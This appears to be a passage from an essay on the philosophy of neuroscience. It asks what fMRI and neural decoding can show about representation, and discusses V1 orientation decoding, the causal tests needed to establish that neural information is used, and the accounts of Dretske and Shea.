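Primary visual cortex (V1) shows how hard it can be to tell what information a decoder uses. Many V1 neurons respond best to edges at a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. In humans, the full range of orientations repeats about every 2 millimetres along the cortex. A 3-millimetre voxel should therefore contain neurons preferring every orientation in roughly equal numbers, and its response should hardly depend on the orientation of the stimulus. Yet in 2005 Kamitani and Tong used voxels of this size to decode the orientation of gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes.

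One explanation is uneven sampling. By chance, a voxel might contain slightly more neurons that prefer vertical than neurons that prefer horizontal, and a decoder could combine these small biases across many voxels. On this account, fMRI picks up a weak signal from the columns themselves.

Another explanation is a coarse map across V1. Each part of V1 might respond slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A horizontal grating would then produce stronger responses in the parts of V1 for the left and right of the visual field, and a vertical grating in the parts for the top and bottom. A decoder could use this large-scale difference to tell the gratings apart without detecting any columns.

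The edge of the stimulus might also be responsible. Experimenters usually show gratings through a window, such as a ring. The change in contrast where the window cuts off the stripes adds components to the image that depend on the angle between the stripes and the edge. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) call this effect vignetting in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. They simulated V1's response to gratings in a ring-shaped window. The simulated voxels preferred lines pointing towards the centre of gaze, even though each voxel's response was a sum over neurons of every orientation preference.

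Roth and colleagues then tested the effect in people. They multiplied the gratings by one of two patterns of light and dark, one varying with distance from the centre and the other with angle around it. The model predicted that changing the pattern would rotate each voxel's preferred orientation by 90 degrees, and it broadly did. A decoder trained and tested with the same pattern was accurate. When trained with one pattern and tested with the other, it was systematically wrong, performing below chance. Shifting the orientation labels by 90 degrees raised its accuracy well above chance. So the decoder had learned something about how the stripes interacted with the pattern around them, which happened to vary with their tilt in the original test.

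However, *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* describes a preference for lines pointing towards the centre of gaze that vignetting cannot explain. This preference also differs from the pattern expected if voxels were sampling columns. Finer-grained information may contribute as well. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* presents evidence for it, and discusses spiral stimuli designed to remove the coarse map's contribution. Two spirals whose lines lean 45 degrees to either side of the direction towards the centre are perpendicular to each other everywhere, but a preference for lines pointing at the centre favours neither. Several sources of information probably coexist, and how much each contributes probably depends on the stimuli.

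Someone who inferred from fMRI decoding that V1 represents orientation would reach a conclusion that most neuroscientists accept, because V1 contains neurons tuned to orientation. But the decoding might have succeeded for a reason unrelated to that tuning. Roth and colleagues note that vignetting could make even neurons with no orientation preference appear to have one.

### Motion and faces

Even high decoding accuracy may be weak evidence that a region represents a feature, as studies of motion suggest. Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, scanned people watching red or green dots that rotated clockwise or counterclockwise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, decoding accuracy was 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+, the human counterpart of the monkey's MT and some of its neighbours. Yet most neurons in MT+ are selective for direction,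 compared with fewer than half in V1. Siegel and colleagues, who recorded directly from neurons in monkeys, found that MT carried the most information about direction of the six regions they sampled.

The reversal probably depends on how neurons are arranged and how the experimenters presented the motion. In *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*, Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014) found a direction-related bias across voxels, which could support this sort of decoding, in V1 and the next two visual areas but not in MT+. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* describes it as a bias towards motion inward from the edge of the display. The layout of MT+ may also hide its information from fMRI. Neighbouring columns there seem to prefer opposite directions, so a voxel that covers both will respond about equally to either. Even voxels of 1.1 millimetres, much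 smaller than usual, may be slightly too large to separate them.

Decoding can also miss information that is present. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared fMRI with recordings of single neurons in the face patches of macaque monkeys, a set of regions involved in recognizing faces. They tried to decode which way a face was pointing and whose face it was. With fMRI, they could decode the direction from every patch, in agreement with the single-neuron data. They could not decode identity from the patches nearest the front of the brain, although the neurons there carried strong information about it.

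The difference was most striking in a patch called AL, where the neurons encode both features. Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to weak clustering of neurons with similar responses. If neurons that respond to the same person are scattered among those that respond to other people, every voxel contains a similar mixture, and averaging across the voxel removes most of the differences between faces.

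These results are consistent with the premise that some procedure must be able to decode a population code, since identity was decodable from the neurons. But an experimenter applies a particular decoder to a particular recording, and the recording may not preserve the code. Comparing two regions by fMRI decoding therefore partly compares how their neurons are laid out. Recording from single neurons avoids this problem, but a decoder might still rely on information that nothing downstream uses.

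### Decoding across different schemes

Even when a region contains the relevant information, the experimenter's description of the stimuli may not match the way the region organizes it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates this with a simulation that decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. A number's decimal form determines its binary form, and that can be enough for decoding to work.

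Suppose four neurons represent the numbers from 0 to 15 in binary, with one neuron each for 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 9 (8 + 1) then activates the first and fourth neurons, and 10 (8 + 2) activates the first and third. An experimenter wants to know whether the population represents the decimal tens digit, which is 0 for numbers up to 9 and 1 for the rest. A linear decoder could weight the neurons by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up the weights of the active ones, and output "1" if the total exceeded 9.5. It would be right for all sixteen numbers, although the binary code contains no tens digit.

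The population's activity does distinguish numbers above 9 from the others, and a downstream neuron could respond to that distinction. But this doesn't show that the brain divides numbers into tens and units. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, make the same point with three simulations in which prediction accuracy was high even though the model's representational scheme differed systematically from the neural one.

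A related ambiguity affects encoding models, which work in the opposite direction and predict neural responses from features of the stimulus. Suppose an experimenter describes each picture by two features, f₁ and f₂, and finds that a voxel's response r is a weighted sum of them, with weights a and b. One can write the same response using the sum and difference of the features:

r = a f₁ + b f₂ = ½(a + b)(f₁ + f₂) + ½(a − b)(f₁ − f₂)

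Both descriptions predict exactly the same responses, so the model's success can't show that the voxel encodes f₁ and f₂ rather than their sum and difference. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this error the "feature fallacy". Assumptions about which weights are likely can narrow the choice, but infinitely many equivalent sets of features remain.

### Categories, errors and forced choices

Gessell and colleagues also raise problems with the labels an experimenter gives a decoder. They imagine a neuroscientist who scans people looking at pictures of living and non-living things, and trains a decoder to tell the two apart. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A colleague later finds the data without her notes and trains a second decoder to tell the small things from the large ones. It does just as well as the first, using the same patterns, so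 the decoding gives no reason to prefer one account of what those patterns represent over the other.

Another experiment could include large animals and small objects. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the best practical response, but argue that some further category could always fit the new pictures too. That objection applies to almost any inference from data to a hypothesis, so it gives little reason to single out decoding. It is stronger against studies that have not tested an obvious rival hypothesis. For example, researchers have decoded bottles and other objects from a part of the visual cortex whose activity also differs between large and small objects and between animals and inanimate things, and separating such correlated features is a distinct problem.

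The same ambiguity makes it hard to say when the brain is wrong. Suppose the first decoder labels a cow "non-living". The first neuroscientist might say that the brain misrepresented the cow, but her colleague would label the same output "large", which is true of cows. The decoder might also be wrong about a cow that the person recognized correctly. A decoder's mistakes are therefore not a reliable guide to the brain's, so decoding alone can't show whether a pattern has the kind of content that can be incorrect.

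Gessell and colleagues see problems with using decoding to identify representations, even if representation requires only a reliable correlation. A decoder with two labels must assign one of them to every stimulus. If it has learned to tell dogs from cats by how friendly they look, it will label a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog" with confidence. It will favour neither label for a rabbit that looks equally friendly and aloof, although a rabbit is more like both animals than a teddy bear is. In a memory experiment, if a decoder favours neither of two items, the person might be recalling both or neither. Adding a third, neutral category helps, but researchers may not know which features the decoder uses to assign things to it.

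### From code to cause

Brette (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, raises a more basic objection to the language researchers use for these results. Saying that neurons "encode" a feature suggests that their activity corresponds to the feature, that it represents the feature, and that the code has effects in the brain. Brette accepts the first claim but rejects the other two, arguing that the word "code" lets people move from a correlation they have measured to a causal claim they have not tested.

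Brette also argues that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the neural activity does not carry. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes in response to both vertical stripes at low contrast and slightly tilted stripes at high contrast. An experimenter who has kept the contrast fixed can work out the tilt from the spike count, but a downstream neuron that receives only the spikes can't. This is a serious problem for claims about single neurons, but less so for claims about populations, because other neurons that respond differently to tilt and contrast may provide the missing information. Experimenters can test whether they do by varying the contrast and seeing whether the same decoder still works.

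The causal complaint is harder to answer with better decoding. Experimenters calculate a spike count over half a second, whereas neurons respond to individual spikes as they arrive. Still, a summary such as a spike count can appear in a true causal explanation. The pressure in a tank summarizes the motion of many molecules, and raising it can burst the tank. If raising a neuron's spike count reliably changed an animal's choice, whatever the exact timing of the spikes, it would be reasonable to cite the count as a cause, but finding out whether it does requires changing the spikes.

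Weiskopf similarly points out in *What Decoding Can't Do* that decoders work equally well whether they predict effects from causes or causes from effects. He distinguishes using neural activity to predict that a mental process is occurring from showing that the activity carries out that process. Decoding is good for the first purpose but can be badly misleading for the second. One study, for example, decoded reinforcement (signals related to reward and punishment) from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain.

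### Decoding as part of a larger case

A defender of decoding can accept most of this and reply that no one should rely on decoding alone. The method's leading advocates already say something like this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decodable information *might* serve as a representation for downstream neurons, and that decoding results only weakly constrain theories of how the brain computes. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen add that researchers can test whether downstream neurons use the information by manipulating the activity and studying the effects on behaviour. On this view, decoding is defeasible evidence, meaning it supports a conclusion that further evidence could overturn.

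How strong the evidence is should depend on how often the decoder would succeed if the region did not represent the feature. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a region represents a feature, and that decoding would succeed 95% of the time if it did. If decoding would also succeed in 80% of regions that don't represent the feature, a success raises the probability only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.34

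or 34%. If it would succeed in only 10% of such regions, the same calculation gives 80%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they suggest that decoding a mouse's choice, which worked in 86% of areas, may tell us little about any one area, while decoding a feature that rarely spreads may tell us a lot. The dictum is wrong as a general rule because it promises strong evidence in both cases.

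Some researchers draw more modest conclusions from decoding. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw objects to the side of their gaze, and the experimenters decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that processes the centre of gaze. The experimenters took this as evidence that later areas send signals back to V1. That conclusion seems to hold even if this part of V1 does not represent the shapes.

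To draw conclusions about representation, researchers need other findings besides successful decoding. Pohl and colleagues distinguish a response's sensitivity to a feature, which decoding measures, from its specificity to that feature and its invariance to other features. Ritchie and colleagues recommend using a psychological model to connect the structure of neural activity to behaviour. In one study they cite, people judged how similar animals and objects were, and the experimenters looked for brain activity with the same pattern of similarities. In the activity that matched best, things seemed to fall along a scale from less to more animate, with no sharp line between animals and objects. Other studies use the structure of neural activity to predict reaction times or errors.

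Ritchie and colleagues think that such results make it implausible that the information is in the wrong format, but admit that the results aren't enough to establish representation. An area that only receives a copy of the relevant activity, like B in the two-area model, could pass the same tests. Gessell and colleagues conclude that robust evidence will probably require intervening on the brain, for example by stimulating it, and that even this will not be enough without better theory. Neuroscientists usually say that certain V1 neurons represent the orientation of an edge. According to predictive coding, a rival theory, the same neurons signal the mismatch between what the brain expected and what the eyes sent. Under either theory, stimulating these neurons could change what an animal sees.

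## What it takes for neural information to be used

Area B in the two-area model carries a lot of easily decoded information about the direction of the dots, but the animal would make the same choices if B were silenced. Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that help describe such cases: a neural state may carry information about a feature, the information may be useful, it may be in a usable format, and something downstream may actually use it.

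### Information, usefulness, format and use

A neural state carries information about a feature if the two are statistically related. The information is useful if it bears on one of the animal's tasks or goals. It is in a usable format for a downstream process if that process could extract it, whether or not it does. A downstream process uses the state if it relies on the state for information about the feature, so that changing the state would change the information available to the process.

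Whether neural information is useful depends on the task. A rat looking for food in a maze may have neurons that respond to the texture of the walls, but texture makes no difference to which turn it should take. The same information would be useful if the rat wanted to climb out. Usefulness also depends on how broadly the task is described, since climbing out might be part of "finding food" but not of "running the maze".

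Information can be useful for a task without being in a format that neurons can use. Knowing which objects are in view matters for many tasks, but in the retina's output that information is still too entangled for a neuron to read by adding up signals. Information can also be easy to read but no help with the task, as signals about wall texture might be in a maze.

Whether neural information is usable depends on the process that would use it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which is readable only to someone with the key. The rest of a person's visual system effectively has the key, because it extracts objects from the retina's output. Researchers often treat linear decodability as a proxy for a usable format. This test may be too strict, because single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations, or too lax, because each neuron receives input from only a small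 fraction of the others. Even well-organized information in one brain area can't be used by another without a connection that delivers it in time.

Neural information can be useful and readable even if nothing uses it. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of dots, parts of their nervous system may carry information about individual dots and small clusters. All of this information could help, but perhaps only some of the states that carry it contribute to the judgement.

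The brain can also use information badly. The person wearing prism glasses has intact, readable signals about where things are, but at first the processes that guide the hand respond to them as they did before the glasses went on. Baker and colleagues suggest thinking of this as misuse of a good signal.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels by which of these properties each concept emphasizes. The table applies these levels to the fusiform face area, a part of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces.

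| Level | What makes a state a representation | A question about the fusiform face area |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It is statistically related to the feature | Does its activity differ when a face is in view? |
| 2. Usefulness or usability | Its information is relevant to a goal, in a usable format, or both | Could a simple decoder pick out faces from its activity? |
| 3. Use | It has a causal role in downstream processes or behaviour | Does disturbing its activity change what the person sees or recognizes? |

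A higher level is not necessarily better, and a state can qualify at a higher level without qualifying at a lower one. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, sometimes fire in a sequence that matches a path the animal has never taken. Such a sequence could be useful for planning, so it can count as a level 2 representation even if it carries no information about the animal's present surroundings.

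The levels also differ in how they treat mistakes. Suppose an electrical socket looks a bit like a face and triggers the same activity in the fusiform face area as a real face. At level 1 there is no mistake, because the activity reliably indicates "a face or something face-like". At level 2, a researcher who assumes that the area's task is to identify people can call this a misrepresentation, but another researcher might assume a different task, and level 2 provides no way to decide who is right. At level 3, researchers start from an actual error, such as a hand closing on empty air, and look for the internal state that caused it.

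At a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster on which level they had in mind when thinking about representation and which they worked at in their publications. Some published at a lower level than they thought at, but none published at a higher one. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits the complaint that readers and authors take "represents" to mean more than a decoding result can support.

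### Why recordings cannot establish use

Pohl and colleagues call a neural response functional if it carries information about a feature and the brain uses that information. Because use is causal, they define the test for it in terms of interventions. Changing the response should change the information about the feature that is available to downstream processes, such as the one that produces an animal's report.

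The two-area model shows why the test has to involve an intervention. In the first brain, the choice follows A, and B is an inert copy of A that is right 95% of the time. Let P(up | B = up) be the probability that the animal chooses "up" on trials when B happens to be up, and P(up | do(B = up)) the probability when an experimenter forces B up. Then:

P(up | B = up) = 0.95

P(up | do(B = up)) = 0.5

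Forcing B up does not change A, which is up on half the trials. In the second brain, the choice follows B, and the recording of B is 95% accurate. The first probability, calculated from the recording, is again 0.95, but the second is 1.

Every correlational measure is calculated from recorded data. The recordings from these two brains have identical statistics, so any such measure must give the same result for both, even though B is functional in only one. Therefore, no correlational measure can establish functionality without further assumptions about what the recordings leave out.

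Holding the stimulus fixed does not solve this problem. If an experimenter looks only at trials with upward motion, B can no longer predict the choice just because both reflect the stimulus. But in the first brain the animal still chooses "up" on 99% of those trials when B is up and on 32% when B is down, because B copies A's errors as well as its correct responses. Pohl and colleagues also mention intersection information, a measure of the information that the feature, the neural response and the behaviour have in common. It is a better guide than decoding accuracy to whether information is used, but it would be well above zero for B in either brain.

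They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. One population of neurons tracks ripeness and informs the decision. Its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and a third area monitors what the person is doing. Activity in all three places is related to both ripeness and eating, but only the first population affects the decision.

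Experimenters can learn something about which information an animal uses by changing the stimulus instead of the brain. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly try to catch cardboard cutouts that share only a worm's general shape and movement. If so, the frogs' response seems to rely only on features that the cutout and the worm share. Such studies help identify the information that guides the behaviour, but not the neurons that supply it.

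Interventions on neurons also need careful interpretation, because stimulating a brain area can change what information is available downstream even if that area didn't supply the information. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating monkeys' frontal eye fields made neurons in V4, a visual area, carry more information about a stimulus. This seems to pass the test, but the frontal eye field might have amplified V4's response without supplying any information about the stimulus. To be functional as a representation of the stimulus, the frontal eye field would have to provide V4 with information about it.

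### Effects on behaviour and effects within the brain

The experiment on V4 measured an effect on another brain area, whereas many researchers look for an effect on what the animal does. Behaviour is easier to observe, and using it as the test requires few assumptions about how the brain is organized. But this test can miss cases where the brain does use the information. If someone keeps a phone number in mind but never needs to dial it, the neural activity that holds the number affects their working memory without changing their outward behaviour.

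de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue for following signals from one area to the next. V1 does not send its output directly to the motor cortex, so the motor cortex is unlikely to be what reads it. Plausible receivers are MT and V2, the next visual area. Perhaps a V1 neuron affects V2 only when certain other V1 neurons fire too, or only when its spikes arrive at the right moment. In that case, V2 would be using the pattern or the timing, and an experimenter who measured the neuron's firing rate would be measuring the wrong thing, even if the rate predicted the animal's behaviour.

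However, if any effect on another neuron counted as use, almost all neural activity would qualify. Suppose area B in the first brain sends its signal to an area C, which responds to it but affects nothing else. B would then affect another area, but would be no more relevant to the animal's choices than before. It seems better to count an internal effect as use only if the receiving process does some job with the information, such as storing it or combining it with other evidence. For the causal-explanatory criterion, that job must also contribute to behaviour, though it can do so indirectly and need not do so on every trial.

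### Who or what is the user

If information is used, something must use it. Positing an observer inside the head who interprets neural activity would explain nothing, because the observer would need representations of its own, and presumably another observer to read them.

Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the user as whatever process or entity receives the representation and performs the task in question. A heater that switches on when current flows from a thermostat is a user in this sense, although it doesn't understand anything. So is a brain area that receives signals about edges and helps to identify objects. The user can also be the whole animal, as when a mouse uses information about the layout of a room to reach its nest. These descriptions are compatible because the mouse uses the information through processes in its brain.

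The smallest candidate for a user of neural information is a single neuron. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* argues that all representations in the brain must ultimately come down to the inputs that individual neurons receive. Neural activity can't affect distant parts of the brain without affecting particular cells. But no single neuron can navigate a room, so explaining navigation will usually require naming a larger user.

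Users can also be outside the animal. Some birds pretend to be injured to draw a predator away from their young, and so exploit the predator's representation of them as easy prey. An engineer could build a login system that recognizes people by their brain waves, whatever those waves do in the brain. A neuroscientist with a decoder is an external user too. If external users counted, successful decoding would guarantee use, and decodability and use would no longer be distinct. de-Wit and colleagues think researchers in much of neuroimaging make roughly this mistake by asking what an experimenter could learn from a signal rather than what the rest of the brain could do with it. Use can explain an animal's behaviour only if the user is the animal or some part of it.

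### The argument for requiring use

The main argument for making use a condition of representation starts from the fact that scientists cite representations to explain behaviour. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, point out that researchers might cite an animal's representation of a predator to help explain why it fled. A state that has no effect on behaviour cannot causally explain it, so such a state is not a representation in the sense that the explanation requires, however closely it tracks the predator.

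It is hard to dispute that neural information with no effect on behaviour cannot causally explain it, provided "no effect" covers more than a single trial. Information that an animal stores but has not yet used is a harder case. The premise that representations are meant to explain behaviour is more open to question, because there are other reasons to talk about them.

de-Wit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a signal is not even information unless a receiver uses it. They imagine two heaters connected to a thermostat. One stays on for as long as current flows, and the other switches on or off each time a pulse arrives. Measuring the current would not reveal what the wire conveys to the heater, because that depends on how the heater responds. This is a good reason not to infer use from a measurement of the signal alone. It is a weaker reason to withhold the word "information", since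 mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the signal and the feature, and is the same whatever the heater does.

Information and format arguably answer legitimate questions in themselves, and Baker and colleagues give several examples. Researchers can ask at which stage of the visual system object identity becomes easy to read, and decoding results could show that their hypothesis is wrong. Finding task-relevant information in a usable format shows how the brain could perform a task, which is often a major step towards finding out how it does. Someone designing a robotic arm controlled by brain activity needs signals that reveal the intended movement, whether or not those signals normally drive the person's muscles.

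The objection is right, but it doesn't refute the argument. The argument concerns representations that are supposed to explain behaviour, and these other projects can use "representation" in another sense. The problem arises when a researcher shows that a region has readable information and concludes from this that the region helps produce the behaviour. Causal use is also not enough for a full explanation. Scientists have known for decades that activity in a frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, helps cause its strikes at prey, but they still disagree about what that activity represents and in what format.

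### Correlation, causal role and purpose

Baker, Lansdell and Kording propose four criteria for saying that neural activity represents a feature. The activity must correspond to the feature, help to cause behaviour concerning the feature, play that causal role exclusively, and serve a purpose. The published version of their account, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), keeps correlation, causal role and purpose but no longer lists exclusivity separately. Neither list includes usable format, perhaps because a process that uses information must already be able to extract it.

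The appeal to purpose, or teleology, is meant to explain mistakes. Many animals take evasive action when a dark shape looms towards them. The neural activity behind this response may track looming shapes more closely than it tracks danger, but evasion is worthwhile because of the danger. To tell whether an animal has made a mistake when it dodges a harmless shadow, one needs to know what the activity is supposed to do, not just what it correlates with and what it causes.

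Philosophers explain purposes of this kind in two main ways. Backward-looking accounts explain them by history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals still have hearts. Forward-looking accounts explain purposes by goals, which they identify by how flexibly a system would adjust its behaviour to reach the same outcome. New functions, such as the first use of hands for signing, are difficult for backward-looking accounts to explain, but forward-looking accounts cover them more easily. However, forward-looking accounts need a criterion for which systems have goals, and under some versions even the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed has them.

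In simple cases the choice between them hardly matters. When a worm follows a chemical gradient towards food, both approaches are likely to give its chemical-sensing neurons the same purpose. The purpose of V1 is less clear. Researchers have proposed that it encodes natural scenes using little energy, that it prepares images for object recognition, and that it helps to establish how certain the animal should be. Someone who claims that V1 activity is mistaken may be relying on one of these proposals without saying so.

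Baker, Lansdell and Kording don't think all research has to meet their criteria. They recommend that scientists who have found only a correlation, or only a causal effect, describe it as such. Their causal criterion is demanding in the 2021 version, where they ask for evidence that the activity's correspondence with the feature is involved in causing the behaviour. In the abstract of the 2022 version, they ask only for a characteristic effect on behaviour, which activity could have even if its correspondence with the feature played no part in producing it.

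## How a correspondence can explain behaviour

A neural state can correspond to a feature and cause behaviour concerning that feature, even though the correspondence plays no part in causing the behaviour. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, with an example quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*. A soprano sings a high passage and the sound shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but it makes no difference to the glass, since nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would have broken it too.

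There are therefore three claims to keep apart:

1. The state corresponds to the feature.
2. The state causes behaviour concerning the feature.
3. The state causes that behaviour because it corresponds to the feature.

Recordings can support the first claim, and stimulating or silencing neurons can support the second. Even if both were established, the third could still be false. In the earlier example, where parietal activity merely speeds up the monkey's answer, the activity's correspondence with direction does not help explain the behaviour, just as the soprano's words do not help explain the effect of her singing.

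The causal-explanatory criterion requires the third claim, and one might doubt that any neural state could meet it. A neuron reacts to the chemical signals that reach it, and would react in the same way whatever had caused them. *How Does Mind Matter?* presents the difficulty as a conflict between widely accepted ideas. Mental states affect behaviour because of their contents, yet the brain's intrinsic properties do not determine those contents. Since intrinsic properties such as voltages seem to be what moves the muscles, the contents seem to play no part in causing behaviour. A correspondence faces the same problem, because it is a relation between the brain and something else. Perhaps, as with the meaning of the soprano's song, what a neural state corresponds to never makes a difference to its effects.

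### Dretske's answer

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes Dretske's view that a behaviour is a process in which an internal state C causes a bodily movement M. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Dretske therefore sets out to explain the process rather than the movement alone. What sets the process going is what he calls its triggering cause, and a structuring cause explains why C causes M rather than some other movement.

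Lockery and Stich give the example of a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closed a circuit and started a motor. This doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The friend may have found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or done it as a joke, and no amount of detail about the strip and the motor would settle which.

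A person who already had beliefs and goals wired up the thermostat. To explain where representation comes from, Dretske needs a case in which nobody does the wiring, and he finds one in learning. A rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. From the start, some state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on (Dretske says that C "indicates" the light), but C does not make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. As this is repeated, C gradually comes to cause pressing, partly because C indicated the light. If C had occurred with noises in the corridor instead, the food would not have linked it to the lever.

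A simplified learning rule shows how a correlation can have this effect even though nothing in the brain detects the correlation. Suppose that each press made while C is active strengthens the connection from C to pressing by one unit if food arrives, and weakens it by one unit if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the light is on when the rat presses with C active. The average change per press is then

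p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If p is 0.9, the connection grows by an average of 0.8 units. If the light is on half the time and C is unrelated to it, p is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Each change depends only on local events, such as spikes and a chemical reward signal. But whether the connection grows over many presses depends on how well C matched the light.

Dretske says that once C has been recruited in this way, it has the function of indicating the light and so represents it. C can now also misrepresent the light. If a reflection activates C while the light is off, the rat will press for nothing.

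Lockery and Stich checked this sketch against the neurobiology of the 1980s. Researchers had found states that vary with stimuli, and sites where stimulation produces movements, but they knew little about how reward connects the two. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which the reward follows a stimulus regardless of what the animal does. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's account fits the known mechanisms of conditioning well but is a poor model of human belief.

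### Whether the physical details do all the work

When the trained rat presses the lever, the present state of its neurons is enough to cause the press. An experimenter who activated C in the dark would also make the rat press. Dretske can accept this because he uses the correspondence to explain why the connection exists, not how it produces a press on a particular trial.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, takes the objection further by pointing out that neuroscience can also identify structuring causes. A complete record of the changes in the rat's synapses would explain why C now causes pressing. So the distinction between two kinds of cause does not, by itself, prevent physical explanations from competing with explanations that cite reasons.

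But explanations at different levels need not compete. Ludwig's own example is a computer that rests on a desk without sinking through it. We can explain this by the desk's solidity or by the electrostatic forces at its surface, and the first explanation is true because something like the second is. The same applies to the rat. A full physical history of its training must include the lamp and the food dispenser, since they determined which presses produced food. "C was usually active when the light was on" summarizes a large part of that history. It also identifies what would have had to be different for the rat to learn something else.

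Ludwig has a subtler objection, which does seem to damage Dretske's account. C represents the light only after learning has recruited it, and by then it already causes pressing, so its representing the light can't explain why it came to cause pressing. The earlier fact that C indicated the light explains that. Dretske could avoid this by saying that a state represents whatever it used to indicate, but then almost anything that has existed for a while would be a representation. According to Ludwig, Dretske replied that content is still relevant because it points to the features that were causally responsible. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't cite those features directly.

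This is a problem for Dretske because he wanted to show that beliefs explain actions by virtue of their content. It is much less of a problem for the causal-explanatory criterion, which requires only that the correspondence help explain the behaviour. Ludwig agrees that, on Dretske's account, the past correspondence explains the behaviour.

Ludwig also objects that behaviour is too flexible for Dretske's account. Someone who believes that you have insulted them might insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If a belief gets its content by being linked to one movement, that content can't explain why the belief later leads to a different movement. Dretske's account works best for an animal with a single signal and a single response, but most brains are more complex.

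### A duplicate with no history

Dretske's account also depends entirely on the past. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of the trained rat. In the box, the duplicate presses the lever when the light comes on, and eats. Its state C occurs when the light is on and causes pressing, but the connection between C and pressing arose by chance, so on Dretske's view nothing in the duplicate represents the light.

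Ludwig finds this sort of result implausible. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what they did by citing their reasons, without first asking about their learning history. One could reply that intuitions about such strange cases aren't worth much. Still, Dretske's account leaves aside why the duplicate succeeds. It gets food on most of its presses, whereas another duplicate whose C fired at random would get food less often. The correspondence between C and the light explains the first duplicate's success, but only in the trained rat does it also explain why the animal is built as it is.

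### Shea's theory

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds both explanations into a more general theory, which starts from a system's task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilised, meaning that producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping the organism to survive. For example, a monkey gets hold of grapes from many starting positions, and it keeps reaching for them because it has got them in the past. Outcomes that people design a system to produce also count, but Shea sets these cases aside when explaining where content comes from, because designers' intentions already have content.

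The theory also needs relations to the world that a system can exploit, such as correlation. A system can exploit a correlation only if the internal state consistently raises, or consistently lowers, the probability of some external condition throughout a region, and does so for a single underlying reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria on meat. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat might also avoid leaves of that shade. If plants containing a toxin happened to be the same shade, the person would be right about the leaves only by luck.

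Shea puts the pieces together with a toy machine that moves along a line and has to recharge at a certain point. One internal register, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, is set to the position of the charger. The machine computes the difference

δ = t − r

and moves at a speed that depends on δ. If the charger is at position 10 and the machine is at 3, δ is 7 and the machine moves right, stopping when δ reaches zero. If someone pushes it to 14, δ is −4 and it comes back. In one version, t changes at random until the machine happens to reach the charger, which then fixes t at its current value. Reaching the charger has now been stabilised by something like learning, and is a task function.

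The correlations explain how the machine performs this task. It gets to the charger because r correctly represents its position and δ correctly represents the distance left to go. Misrepresentation explains why it fails. If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the machine will stop at 8, where r reads 10, and its battery will run down.

Many other conditions also correlate with r. If a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, r will vary with the brightness around the machine. This correlation can explain how the machine reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains, without such an extra link, how the machine performs the task. He calls that correlation "unmediated explanatory information". This rule excludes some candidates but may leave more than one.

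If a correlation helps explain the system's success, strengthening it should make success more likely, and weakening it should make success less likely. In the two-area model, noise in the copying from A to B would weaken B's correlation with the direction of the dots but wouldn't make the animal's choices less accurate. Noise in A would cause more wrong choices. By this test, A represents the direction and B doesn't, at least for this task.

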